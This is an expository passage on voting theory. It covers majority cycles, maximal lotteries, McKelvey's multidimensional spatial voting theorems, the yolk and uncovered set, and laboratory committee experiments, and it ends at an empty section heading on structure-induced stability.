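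Suppose w beats x by 9 votes, x beats y by 7, and y beats w by 5. Minimax picks w because its only defeat is the smallest of the three. Then z enters, losing to w by 1 vote but beating x by 3 and y by 11. Minimax now picks z because its only defeat is by 1 vote, even though w won before z entered and beats z head to head. The uncovered set still includes w among the winners, but it also includes y and z.

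Asking for less decisiveness doesn't help much. A weaker demand is that any two-option vote that isn't tied have a single winner, and that a newcomer that loses to a current winner never increase the number of winners. Holliday and colleagues show that fair rules can meet both this demand and the earlier requirement about newcomers with up to five options, but not with six.

There is also a case for minimax despite its spoilers. Under some rules, a voter can get a better result by staying home. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) covers rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one and depend only on the proportion of voters with each ranking. With three candidates, such a rule can prevent voters from gaining by staying home only if it always chooses among minimax's winners.

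### How many options survive in practice

How much these trade-offs matter depends on how often the rules leave several options. If a coin toss decides every pairwise majority contest and there are many options, the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the minimal covering set almost always contain every option. The bipartisan set contains half of them on average. Results like these encouraged a search for more selective rules, and *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* describes the principle guiding that search as "smaller is better."

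But coin tosses are a bad model of voters. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, contrast these results with studies of real preferences, where a Condorcet winner usually exists and is the only option in every set. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, found in simulations with up to 21 options that maximal lotteries also narrow the choice, giving a positive probability to fewer than four options on average and often to only one.

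In public elections, the choice among these rules rarely changes the winner. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports on research using about 3,000 ranked-ballot elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia. In over 99% of them, Condorcet methods picked the same winner as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. The rules are more likely to disagree when small groups choose among many options, because a Condorcet winner is more often missing in those cases.

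### Should chance decide?

In a symmetrical cycle, a group that needs a single outcome has to break the tie. A chair's casting vote gives one person more power than the rest, and a fixed order of voting favors some options over others. A lottery avoids both problems and, if the list of options is settled, gives nobody a reason to fight over the agenda.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, offer a more general argument based on two requirements. First, if two electorates would each choose the same result, the combined electorate should choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants should share the original's probability as they would if the group were choosing only among them. They prove that no rule without lotteries can meet both requirements and still usually produce a definite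 choice. They also prove that, once lotteries are allowed, the only rule that meets both is to choose a maximal lottery.

Maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and a voter can't manipulate them when there is one. The best-known alternative, *random dictatorship*, draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's favorite. It removes any incentive to misreport one's preferences, but an option that 60% of voters rank first would lose 40% of the time.

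Chance can also improve the worst case. Suppose voters and options are points in a space, and voters prefer nearer options. The best guarantee a rule without randomness can give is that the winner's average distance from the voters is at most three times that of the best option. A maximal lottery gives the same guarantee on average. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) credits Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu with showing that combining maximal lotteries with certain other rules gives a better guarantee.

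The most obvious objection is that people dislike leaving important decisions to chance. Brandl and his coauthors accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, although ancient Athens chose many of its officials by lot. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who studied maximal lotteries in 1992, thought them entirely fair but doubted "whether society will accept such an extensive reliance on chance in public decision-making".

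A lottery also carries risk. A group that chooses a place for lunch every day can expect good and bad draws to even out, but members of a group that decides only once may reasonably prefer a safe compromise. The lottery's guarantee concerns how often voters prefer one outcome to another, not how strongly.

The guarantee also ends when the draw is made. If the lottery over a, b and c produces a, two of the three voters would rather have c, and they can still propose it. The group therefore needs a rule that makes the draw final, and a majority has to be willing to keep that rule after losing. Any method of choosing from a cycle has this problem, but a majority may find it easier to reopen a decision made by random draw.

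Many of these objections are weaker when the group can divide the outcome. Brandl and his coauthors point out that the probabilities can serve as shares of a budget or of time, so three options with probabilities of one third would each get a third. A language model can similarly give different answers on different occasions. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that one training method based on this game mixes answers exactly when no answer is a Condorcet winner.

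## Why majority winners vanish when several issues are decided together

Black's median voter theorem guarantees a majority winner when a group decides a single issue and preferences are single-peaked. But many decisions cover several issues at once. A budget sets spending on dozens of programs, and a party platform takes positions on taxes, immigration and defense. Even when each issue has a clear majority winner on its own, a majority winner among whole packages almost never exists. Without one, a series of majority votes can lead from virtually any package to any other.

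### Policies as points

The *spatial model* of voting represents each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. A single issue gives a line, and two issues give a plane. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) traces the formal version to Black's work on committees. Each voter has an ideal point in this space, and voters are usually assumed to have *Euclidean preferences*. This means that a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point in a straight line, and is indifferent if the distances are equal. With two issues, the policies that a voter prefers to a given policy x therefore fill the inside of a circle centered on the voter's ideal point and passing through x.

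This is a strong assumption. It means that a voter cares equally about both issues, and that the voter's view on one doesn't depend on how the other is decided. But it simplifies the geometry, and the main results hold without it.

Suppose a three-member town council is setting the budgets for roads and schools. A proposal (x, y) changes the roads budget by x million dollars and the schools budget by y million. Member A wants no changes, so A's ideal point is (0, 0). B wants 4 million more for roads and C wants 4 million more for schools, so their ideal points are (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the council votes on each budget separately, the median is zero both times and A gets (0, 0). But B and C would both prefer (2, 2), which is about 2.8 from each of their ideal points instead of 4.

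The *win set* of a policy contains all the policies that beat it. We can find the win set of (1, 1) by drawing a circle through (1, 1) around each member's ideal point. Any policy inside two of the circles beats (1, 1), because two of the three members prefer it. The circles overlap in three petal-shaped regions, one for each pair of members, which meet at (1, 1) and have their tips at (3, 3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The *core* is the set of policies whose win sets are empty, meaning that no majority would replace them with anything else.

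### Median lines and Plott's condition

A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. When the number of voters is odd, each direction has exactly one median line, and it passes through at least one ideal point.

Any policy that is not on every median line loses to some other policy. Suppose x is not on the median line M, and let x′ be its mirror image on the other side. Voters whose ideal points are on M are equally far from x and x′, and voters beyond M are closer to x′. Both groups therefore prefer any point strictly between x and x′ to x. Together they make up a majority, since fewer than half of the voters are on x's side of M, so x loses to every such point.

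A core policy must therefore lie on every median line, and with an odd number of voters, any policy that lies on every median line is in the core. Suppose every median line passes through c, and someone proposes another policy y. The perpendicular bisector of the segment joining c and y separates the voters who are closer to c from those who are closer to y. The median line parallel to this bisector passes through c, so a majority of the ideal points lie on that median line or on the side away from y, and all of those voters prefer c. With an odd number of voters, then, a policy is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it, and such a policy is a Condorcet winner.

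The economist Charles Plott published the best-known form of this result in 1967. If no two voters share an ideal point, c is in the core exactly when one voter's ideal point is at c and the others form pairs that c lies directly between. The two voters in each pair want to move in opposite directions, however far they are from c, so they never both support a change. Miller notes that Black and R. A. Newing anticipated the result in 1951, and that a weaker condition is enough when several voters share the central ideal point. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the result to a continuous distribution of voters. For every cone of directions starting at c, the share of voters who most want to move in those directions must equal the share who most want to move in the opposite ones.

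For three voters, Plott's condition requires one ideal point to lie on the straight line between the other two. The council's ideal points form a triangle, so the council has no core.

Five voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (−3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −5) do have a majority winner, at (0, 0), because the voters to the left and right cancel out, as do those above and below. Of any two policies, the one closer to (0, 0) wins, so the group's preferences are the same as the central voter's.

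Now suppose the voter at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.2). The policy (−0.01, 0.1) then beats (0, 0) by three votes to two:

| Voter's ideal point | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (−0.01, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 3.000 | 2.992 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.020 | 1.015 |
| (0, 2) | 2.000 | 1.900 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.100 |
| (0, −5) | 5.000 | 5.100 |

No other point has become the core, because the core would have to be at a voter's ideal point, and each of the other four is a corner of the group, with everyone else to one side. On a line, a small change in one voter's position moves the majority winner slightly or not at all, but on a plane it can eliminate the winner. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) uses a similar five-voter figure to show that Plott's arrangement need not survive "even the slightest change in preferences."

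Exact pairing is extremely unlikely in practice, so with an odd number of voters the core is almost always empty. The practical effect can still be small. In this example, every policy that beats (0, 0) is within 0.3 of it.

### Five votes that leave everyone worse off

Each side of the council's triangle is a median line. If we reflect a policy across a side, the two members at the ends of that side are indifferent between the old policy and the new one. A proposal just short of the reflection gets both their votes and wins two to one.

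Suppose the draft budget is (1, 1), and someone makes five proposals in a row using this method. The table gives the exact reflections, but each actual proposal stops slightly short of its reflection.

| Vote | Policy that wins | In favor | Against | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | | | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | (3, 3) | B, C | A | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
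| 2 | (3, −3) | A, B | C | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | (7, 1) | B, C | A | 7.1 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | (−7, 1) | A, C | B | 7.1 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 | (3, 11) | B, C | A | 11.4 | 11.0 | 7.6 |

Each vote leaves its two supporters almost exactly as well off as before and puts the whole loss on the third member. B loses nothing in the first three votes, being in the majority each time, and then loses heavily in the fourth. After the fourth vote, all three members already like the policy less than the original draft. After the fifth vote the council has added 3 million dollars to the roads budget and 11 million to the schools budget, although nobody wanted more than 4 million extra for either.

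If somebody now proposes (1, 1) again, it wins unanimously. The six votes form a majority cycle that passes through Pareto-dominated policies, as the earlier four-option cycle did.

### McKelvey's theorems

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such paths exist whenever preferences are Euclidean, the policy space has at least two dimensions and there is no core (*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, 1976). Under these conditions, for any two policies x and y, however extreme y is, a finite sequence of policies leads from x to y, and each policy beats the one before it by majority vote. Since another sequence leads from y back to x, all policies belong to one cycle, and the top cycle is the entire space.

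McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced Euclidean preferences with much weaker assumptions. He required only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. His conclusion is also slightly weaker, namely that a majority path generally connects "almost any two points." The cycle can stop short of the whole space only if its boundary meets extremely restrictive conditions. The theorem also covers other voting rules under which exactly one side has enough votes to win, however the voters divide.

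There is a fairly short proof for an odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences on a plane. It builds on the arguments in Miller and in Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*.

1. Since there is no core, the median lines don't all pass through one point. Draw the smallest circle that meets all of them, which McKelvey named the *yolk*. Let c be its center and r its radius. At least three median lines just touch the circle, and three of them form a triangle around it. For the council, this is the triangle ABC, and r is about 1.17.
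2. Take any policy x. At least one side of the triangle has x and c on the same side of it and is at least r away from x. (If we count distances to the far side of a line as negative, the average of x's distances from the three lines, weighted by the lengths of the triangle's sides, is always r.) Reflect x across that line. If x is a distance a from the line, its squared distance from c increases by 4ar, which is at least 4r². A proposal just short of the reflection wins and gains nearly as much. Repeating this moves the policy as far from c as we like.
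3. Let y be the policy we want to reach, and continue until the current policy, u, is more than 2r farther from c than y is. Then y beats u. The line that separates voters closer to y from voters closer to u now has the whole yolk on y's side. The median line parallel to it meets the yolk, so it is also on y's side, and a majority of voters are closer to y.

The path moves gradually farther from the center of the yolk, and the last vote then jumps to the destination. The council's five votes illustrate the outward part. From (3, 11), about 10 from the center, one more vote can reach any policy within about 7.6 of the center. The yolk is much smaller in the five-voter example, so reaching a distant policy there would take far more votes.

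### Gradual change and the number of issues

McKelvey's paths depend on jumps. In the council's first vote, the policy jumps across BC, the line between B's and C's ideal points. Suppose instead that policy could change only in small steps, each supported by a majority. B and C would both support moving from (1, 1) toward the line. Once the policy reached the line, any further step would hurt at least one of them, so their coalition would break up.

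Norman Schofield studied these continuous paths in a 1978 paper. Miller says people often confuse its theorem with McKelvey's, although on a plane it implies that gradual paths stay essentially within the Pareto set, the policies that cannot be changed to benefit one voter without hurting another. For the council, that set is the triangle ABC. Gradual majority voting could move the policy within the triangle but could not take it to (3, 11).

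Additional issues give gradual paths more room, because there are more directions in which a new majority can agree to move. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, gives the number of dimensions at which different kinds of instability appear for almost all smooth preferences:

| Result | Dimensions, odd number of voters | Dimensions, even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| The core is empty | 2 or more | 3 or more |
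| There are cycles arbitrarily close to every policy | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| Majority paths connect all policies within each of a finite number of regions | 3 | 4 |
| There is only one such region | 4 or more | 5 or more |

Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs of these thresholds for the core's disappearance were incorrect, and worked out what their method did imply. Saari then found the exact thresholds. For simple majority rule, the core still disappears at two dimensions with an odd number of voters and at three with an even number.

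Some results for larger required majorities did change. McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* states that if a proposal needs q of n votes, the core is almost always empty once there are 2q − n + 1 dimensions, at least when the policy space has no boundary. With 35 voters and 30 votes required, that is 26 dimensions, but Saari showed that a core can survive small changes in preferences in this case. The error did not affect McKelvey's theorems about paths between policies, which assume there is no core.

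### Even numbers of voters

An even number of voters makes a core somewhat more likely, because a proposal needs at least two more votes in favor than against to pass. When four voters decide two issues, a core always exists. If their ideal points form a four-sided figure with no inward corners, the core is the point where the diagonals cross. If one voter's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is the core.

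This advantage disappears quickly in larger groups. Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, considers 2m voters with ideal points drawn independently from any distribution on a plane that gives every line zero probability. The chance of a core is at most 2 × m!/mᵐ, which is about 3% with 12 voters and less than 0.1% with 20.

A core policy is also weaker when the number of voters is even, since it may only tie with some alternatives. Suppose four voters have ideal points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The core is (0, 0), but a vote between it and (0.5, 0.5) is a two–two tie. The group can still reach the core in two steps, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and then to (0, 0), each by three votes to one. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove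 that for any even number of voters from four up, a finite sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to the core. They assume Euclidean preferences, no three ideal points on a line, and a core consisting of one point that is in the interior of the policy space and is not any voter's ideal point.

That result depends on the geometry. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle, and the fifth ties with each of them. The fifth option is the core, but it never wins a vote, so the group will choose it only if it starts as the status quo.

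### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can restore the core by requiring more votes to change policy. Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that, with m issues, a core is certain to exist if a proposal needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. If a proposal can pass with that share or less, some arrangements of voters have no core. The share to exceed is two-thirds for two issues, three-quarters for three and ten-elevenths for ten. Two of the council's three votes are exactly two-thirds, which is not enough. If the council required unanimity, every policy in the triangle would be in the core.

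If there are two issues and voters have Euclidean preferences, the core is never empty when a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes to pass. Each coalition that can pass a proposal leaves out less than a third of the voters, so any three such coalitions have a member in common. For each coalition, draw the smallest convex region that contains all its members' ideal points. Any three of these regions overlap at the shared member's ideal point, so by Helly's theorem all the regions share a point. That point is in the core because it lies in every coalition's region, and no coalition can move from a policy inside its region to one that is closer to every member's ideal point.

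An example from papal elections in Saari's paper helps explain why the number of issues matters. When a simple majority of cardinals could elect a pope, the losing side sometimes set up a rival, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council began to require two-thirds. The scholar R. Kieckhefer's explanation is that a rival's supporters would then have to persuade half of the pope's original supporters to change sides. Saari assumes that each defector must be won over on a separate issue. If a proposal needs q of n votes to pass, the n − q losers need 2q − n defectors to reach q votes themselves. This number is also the largest number of dimensions in which a core at a voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences.

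Greenberg's thresholds cover the worst possible arrangement of voters, and more typical arrangements need much smaller majorities. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a 64% rule is enough for any number of issues if, roughly, voters' ideal points are concentrated around a center and thin out away from it, without separate clusters. No proposal can then get 64% of the vote against the average of all the ideal points. Miller gives two examples with two dimensions and 435 voters, the size of the US House of Representatives. Voters are scattered around a center in one example and form two polarized clusters in the other. In both, requiring 230 votes instead of a simple majority of 218 is enough to produce a core.

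These rules have a drawback. A higher threshold makes the core larger, and any policy in the core stays in force once adopted. If voters change their minds, the policy may still be in the core, leaving the group unable to replace it. Miller regards a small core, ideally a single policy, as the best outcome.

### What the theorems don't predict

McKelvey's theorems prove that a path exists. They contain no probabilities and no account of who makes proposals or why, so they don't imply that outcomes will be random or extreme. A group could satisfy every condition of the theorems and still choose moderate policies nearly every time.

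Many readers drew stronger conclusions. Fiorina and Shepsle complained in 1980 that the theorems had caused "much mischief." Some scholars had inferred that "anything can happen" and that politics had no regularities for a science to explain. A set of lecture slides, *Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)*, calls the idea that McKelvey proved "chaos" a common misinterpretation, but accepts that the theorem implies that whoever controls the agenda is quite powerful. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) compares that power to a magician's ability to make a naive volunteer pick a particular card.

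An agenda setter would rarely want to use the full range of paths. Suppose the council has reached (−7, 1) and C makes the last proposal. C would propose (0, 4) rather than (3, 11), because (0, 4) is C's own ideal point and all three members prefer it to (−7, 1). The slides present a more general result under the name "Dougherty-Edward theorem". If the last proposer knows everyone's preferences and chooses strategically, and a best winning proposal exists, the outcome is not Pareto-dominated. If everyone preferred some other policy, that policy would also have passed, and the proposer would have done better to propose it.

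Feld and colleagues list the assumptions under which an agenda setter has complete control. McKelvey recognized most of them in 1976. The council example shows how much each one matters.

- The setter must know every voter's preferences. Someone who misjudged B's ideal point by a little could propose a point just beyond the true reflection and lose the vote.
- Voters must act on tiny differences. If the first proposal stops 0.01 short of (3, 3), the policy moves by 2.8 but ends up less than 0.005 closer to B and C. If they wouldn't bother to change the budget for so little, the setter has to make less ambitious proposals.
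- Voters must vote sincerely, without looking ahead or making deals with each other. B and C vote for (3, 3) in the first round, but if they knew that the sequence ended at (3, 11), they would have good reason to keep (1, 1). Sincere voting is more plausible if the setter reveals proposals one at a time.
- The setter must be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however far apart, and to decide their order. Under a rule that the original policy enters the last vote, (3, 11) would face (1, 1) and lose unanimously.

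Feld and colleagues also argue that agenda control has limits even if voters vote sincerely and the setter knows their preferences exactly. The theorem guarantees that the number of votes needed is finite, but it can be impractically large.

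## How far majority voting can wander in practice

Feld and colleagues set a lower limit on the number of votes in McKelvey's majority paths. The limit depends on the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line. The yolk's center, c, marks the middle of the voters' positions roughly as a median does on a line. The yolk's radius, r, measures how far the group is from having a core, and is zero when all the median lines pass through one point. The results below assume an odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences.

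### The limit on a single vote

One majority vote can move policy at most 2r further from c. The last vote in the proof of McKelvey's theorem depends on this limit, which comes from a short calculation. Suppose y beats x. Let d be the distance from c to x, D the distance from c to y, and s the distance between x and y.

1. As in that proof, x would win if the whole yolk were on x's side of the line that separates the voters closer to x from those closer to y. So if c is on x's side, it is no more than r from that line.
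2. By ordinary coordinate geometry, the distance from c to this line is (D² − d²)/2s, counting distances on x's side as positive. So D² − d² ≤ 2rs.
3. Going from x to y by way of c can't be shorter than going directly, so s ≤ D + d. Since D² − d² = (D − d)(D + d), it follows that D − d ≤ 2r.

After k votes, then, policy can be at most 2kr further from c than it was at the start.

The three-member council has ideal points at A(0, 0), B(4, 0) and C(0, 4). Its yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with center at about (1.17, 1.17) and radius about 1.17, so the limit is about 2.34 per vote. The five votes that took the council from (1, 1) to (3, 11) are all within this limit. As before, each actual proposal stops slightly short of the policy in the table.

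| Vote | Policy that wins | Distance from c | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 0.24 | |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 2.59 | 2.34 |
| 2 | (3, −3) | 4.55 | 1.97 |
| 3 | (7, 1) | 5.83 | 1.28 |
| 4 | (−7, 1) | 8.17 | 2.34 |
| 5 | (3, 11) | 10.00 | 1.82 |

The council would need at least 43 votes to get 100 away from c, and some of them would have to be very strange. The last step of the calculation is an equality only when c lies directly between x and y, so a path gets close to the limit only by jumping from one side of the yolk to the other, as in the first and fourth votes. By the end of such a path, each proposal would replace a budget nearly 100 million dollars off center with one equally far off in the opposite direction.

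The true minimum number of votes may be higher, because the calculation uses only the size and position of the yolk. Feld and colleagues give the example of three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If policy starts at c and the target is slightly less than 4r away, the limit allows a path of two votes, but the shortest path takes three.

### Moving back toward the center

Moving inward is much easier. A policy that is more than 2r closer to c than the status quo always wins, so a council whose current policy was 100 from c could adopt any policy within about 97 of c in a single vote. If the gap is smaller, the more central policy may lose a direct vote, but Feld and colleagues prove that two votes are always enough to reach it. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and they show that a policy can cover only policies further from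 c than itself. The status quo therefore can't cover a more central target, so the target either beats the status quo or beats a third policy that beats the status quo.

Suppose the council has moved from (1, 1) to a point slightly short of (3, 3). A direct vote to go back would fail, because B and C are slightly better off than before. But A and B would vote for (4, 0), B's ideal point, and A and C would then vote to replace it with (1, 1).

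In McKelvey's theorems, all policies belong to one cycle, but an agenda setter who wants to move policy away from the center has to plan a long and erratic series of votes. Anyone who gets to make a proposal along the way can undo most of that movement at once.

### When proposals must stay near the status quo

Groups often expect a new proposal to resemble existing policy, by formal rule or informal norm. This limit shortens each inward step but otherwise hardly affects inward movement. It severely restricts outward movement, because it rules out the large jumps across the yolk.

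Feld and colleagues calculated the effect for a yolk of radius 1 when proposals must be within 6 units of the status quo. Without that restriction, each vote could move the outcome as much as 2 units farther from c.

| Current distance from c | Greatest distance after one more vote | Share of the unrestricted maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.000 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.583 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.083 | 54% |
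| 7 | 7.810 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.583 | 29% |
| 15 | 15.395 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.199 | 10% |

These numbers follow from the second step of the calculation for a single vote. With r = 1 and s = 6, the squared distance from c can grow by at most 12 per vote, so the farther out policy already is, the less distance a vote can add. Going from 2 to 30 takes at least 14 votes without the restriction and at least 75 with it. Even 75 may be too low, because Feld and colleagues thought that a restriction of this kind would eventually stop outward movement altogether when there are only two issues, though they did not try to prove it.

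### Competition and the uncovered set

In many political processes, several people compete to have their proposals adopted, and the likely range of outcomes is narrower than what a determined agenda setter could produce. In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), McKelvey examined three such processes: two candidates competing for a large electorate, small committees whose members can cooperate, and legislatures whose members create the agenda and vote with the final outcome in mind. He showed that equilibrium behavior in all three leads to outcomes in the uncovered set, which contains the policies that no other policy covers.

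If x covers y, a candidate who runs on x beats one who runs on y, and also beats every opponent the y candidate would beat. A candidate who wants to win therefore has no reason to run on y. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) extends this argument to legislators, who shouldn't bother promoting a covered policy that is likely to lose later.

The limit on a single vote also bounds the uncovered set. If a policy y is more than 4r from the center c, then c beats y, because y is more than 2r further out. Any policy that beats c is within 2r of c, so it is also more than 2r closer to c than y is, and it beats y too. Therefore c covers every such y, and the uncovered set must lie within 4r of c.

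This bound adds nothing for the council. The uncovered set always lies inside the Pareto set, which here is the triangle of ideal points, and a circle with a radius of 4r, or about 4.7, contains that entire triangle. The bound is informative only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters.

### Does the yolk shrink as groups grow?

Feld and colleagues wrote in 1989 that adding voters is unlikely to enlarge the yolk and "probably shrinks" it, citing their own earlier work on its size. Grofman and Feld illustrate this with nine voters spaced evenly around a circle. The yolk's radius is then about 17% of the circle's, compared with 50% for three evenly spaced voters. With 101 voters it would be 1.6%, and moving the outcome from the center to the circle would take at least 33 votes. With three voters, the limit does not rule out making that move in a single vote.

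Even spacing is a favorable case. Suppose the council had 99 members instead of three, split into parties of 33, with one party at each of the ideal points of A, B and C. The median lines would be the same as before, and so would the yolk. Extra voters shrink the yolk by filling in the space between existing positions, and disciplined parties of similar size don't do that. So whether a legislature with hundreds of members has a tiny yolk depends on how their ideal points are distributed.

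### Committees in the laboratory

The geometry limits what can happen, but it doesn't determine what people will do when nobody controls the agenda. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, reports the classic experiments. Five people had to choose a point on a plane. Each had an assigned ideal point and earned more money the closer the final choice was to it. The committee started from a point near the edge that suited nobody. Members could propose replacements, which a majority could adopt, and the session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

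In one series of Fiorina and Plott's committee experiments, a member's ideal point was the core, and in another, a small shift in that point left no core. Committees that had a core chose outcomes close to it, and the core predicted best of the theories Fiorina and Plott compared. But outcomes also clustered in the middle of the plane when there was no core. This surprised the two researchers, who began to "wonder whether some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered and used."

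The size of the yolk makes the result less surprising. Fiorina and Plott removed the core by moving one voter a little, which produces only a small yolk. The theorems distinguish sharply between having a core and not having one, but the limits on each vote change gradually with the yolk's radius, r. Two groups with nearly the same ideal points should therefore behave in nearly the same way, as they did. For the same reason, the comparison was not a demanding test of whether majority voting is ever chaotic, which would need a configuration with a large yolk.

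Committees playing for much smaller sums behaved considerably differently, so these findings shouldn't be applied to groups whose members hardly care about the decision.

The uncovered set was an obvious candidate for the missing theory, but for years nobody could test it because it was too hard to locate in a continuous space. In 1986 McKelvey had suggested a brute-force method, which was to cover the plane with a grid and check, for each point, whether one or two majority votes were enough to reach it from every other point. William Bianco and his coauthors did this once ordinary computers were fast enough, using a coarse grid to find roughly where the set was and a finer one to check the points there. When they reanalyzed the 15 Fiorina–Plott committees without a core, 12 of the outcomes were inside the uncovered set and another was very close to it. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration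 Models of Committee Decision Making*, report that about 90% of outcomes were inside the set across nearly a dozen of the best-known committee experiments.

How impressive that result is depends on how much of the plane the uncovered set covers. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, ran new experiments in which this varied. Their five-person committees met through computers and could exchange unlimited anonymous messages, and the computer chose each proposer at random. Two configurations differed in only one member's ideal point, but the uncovered set filled about 64% of the Pareto set in the first and 18% in the second. A committee that picked a point at random from the Pareto set would land in the uncovered set most of the time in the first configuration, so only the second is much of a test. They also ran groups of 35 with pencil and paper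 and little or no communication. Across the experiments, outcomes fell overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the ideal points changed.

But another theory predicts the results of the same experiments equally well. The *strong point* is the policy with the smallest win set, which is the area of alternatives that would defeat it. It is the spatial version of the Copeland winner. According to Grofman and Godfrey, policies with small win sets, which lie near the strong point, also account for about 90% of the outcomes in the earlier experiments. The two theories are hard to separate because they predict outcomes in nearly the same place. For the council, the strong point is the draft budget, (1, 1), which is only 0.24 from the center of the yolk.

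Grofman and Godfrey also point out that neither theory explains how a committee reaches its decision. Members of these groups can't have computed an uncovered set, since specialists took more than twenty years to learn how. A simpler possibility is that people make proposals, most proposals fail against a central policy, and eventually a majority is ready to stop. That would produce the same clustering without any foresight.

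None of these committees had a permanent agenda setter, let alone one who wanted an extreme outcome and knew everyone's preferences. So the experiments are good evidence that majority voting does not drift far on its own when ideal points are arranged in these ways, but much weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation.

### Is it geometry or fairness?

Central policies are also attractive because they tend to treat people roughly equally. A point in the middle of five ideal points leaves nobody with very little money. Members who care about equality might therefore choose central outcomes for reasons unrelated to covering or the yolk.

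Early evidence suggested that committees' choices depended on more than the majority relation. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook reported in *Experiments on the Core* (1981) that the existence of a core did not by itself determine what committees chose. Jan Sauermann and André Kaiser (2010) later found that self-interest and fairness were the main influences on individual behavior in majority decisions.

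In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Sauermann reused two of the original Fiorina–Plott configurations but had each committee make a series of decisions with the same preferences. Again, it made no noticeable difference whether there was a core. But when there was one, outcomes moved away from it as the experiment went on. This is hard to explain if members vote only according to their own payoffs, because a policy can then beat another only if it is closer to the core.

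Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, tested the fairness explanation directly. Five-member committees again chose points on a plane, with payoffs that fell with distance from each member's ideal point. He changed which points gave members roughly equal payoffs, while keeping the uncovered set the same size and in the same place. The share of decisions inside the uncovered set was 94% when those points were inside it and 4% when they were outside.

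This result is about as clear as any in the field, and it changes how to interpret the earlier 90% figure. In most experiments the uncovered set and the fair outcomes overlap, so when one predicts well, the other does too. When Sauermann separated them, committees chose the fair outcomes. Sauermann concludes that concern for others is the real reason majority decisions are predictable.

Fairness may not explain every case, though. Outcomes clustered in Fiorina and Plott's committees even though the members did not know each other's payoffs and so could not have aimed for exactly equal ones.

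Sauermann's result is also consistent with the theorems. He located the uncovered set by assuming that members care only about their own earnings. Members who also value an equal division have different preferences over the same points, so their uncovered set would be elsewhere, probably nearer the equal outcomes. If everyone gives some weight to the same fair outcome, their preferences are more alike, and majorities have less reason to keep replacing one policy with another.

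Fairness may also be easier to act on in a laboratory, where payoffs are in money. Members of a legislature deciding on immigration and defense may not agree on what outcome is equal. In that case a shared sense of fairness limits changes in policy less, and the size of the yolk matters more.

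## Rules that make majority decisions stable

According to the theorems, when a group decides several issues at once, some majority almost always prefers a different result. Yet most laws stay in force for years, and a new budget rarely loses to a rival budget a week later. The economist Gordon Tullock asked about this in a 1981 article titled "Why So Much Stability?"

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had published one answer two years earlier. The theorems assume that members can propose anything, but real groups have rules about who may propose what. An outcome is a *structure-induced equilibrium* if it is stable because the rules bar the proposals that would beat it. A great many policies might defeat it if the rules allowed a vote on them. Members' preferences alone are enough to make a core policy stable.

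Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, distinguish preference cycles from voting cycles. Majorities may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, but the group can stay at A for decades if nobody is allowed to propose B.

### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

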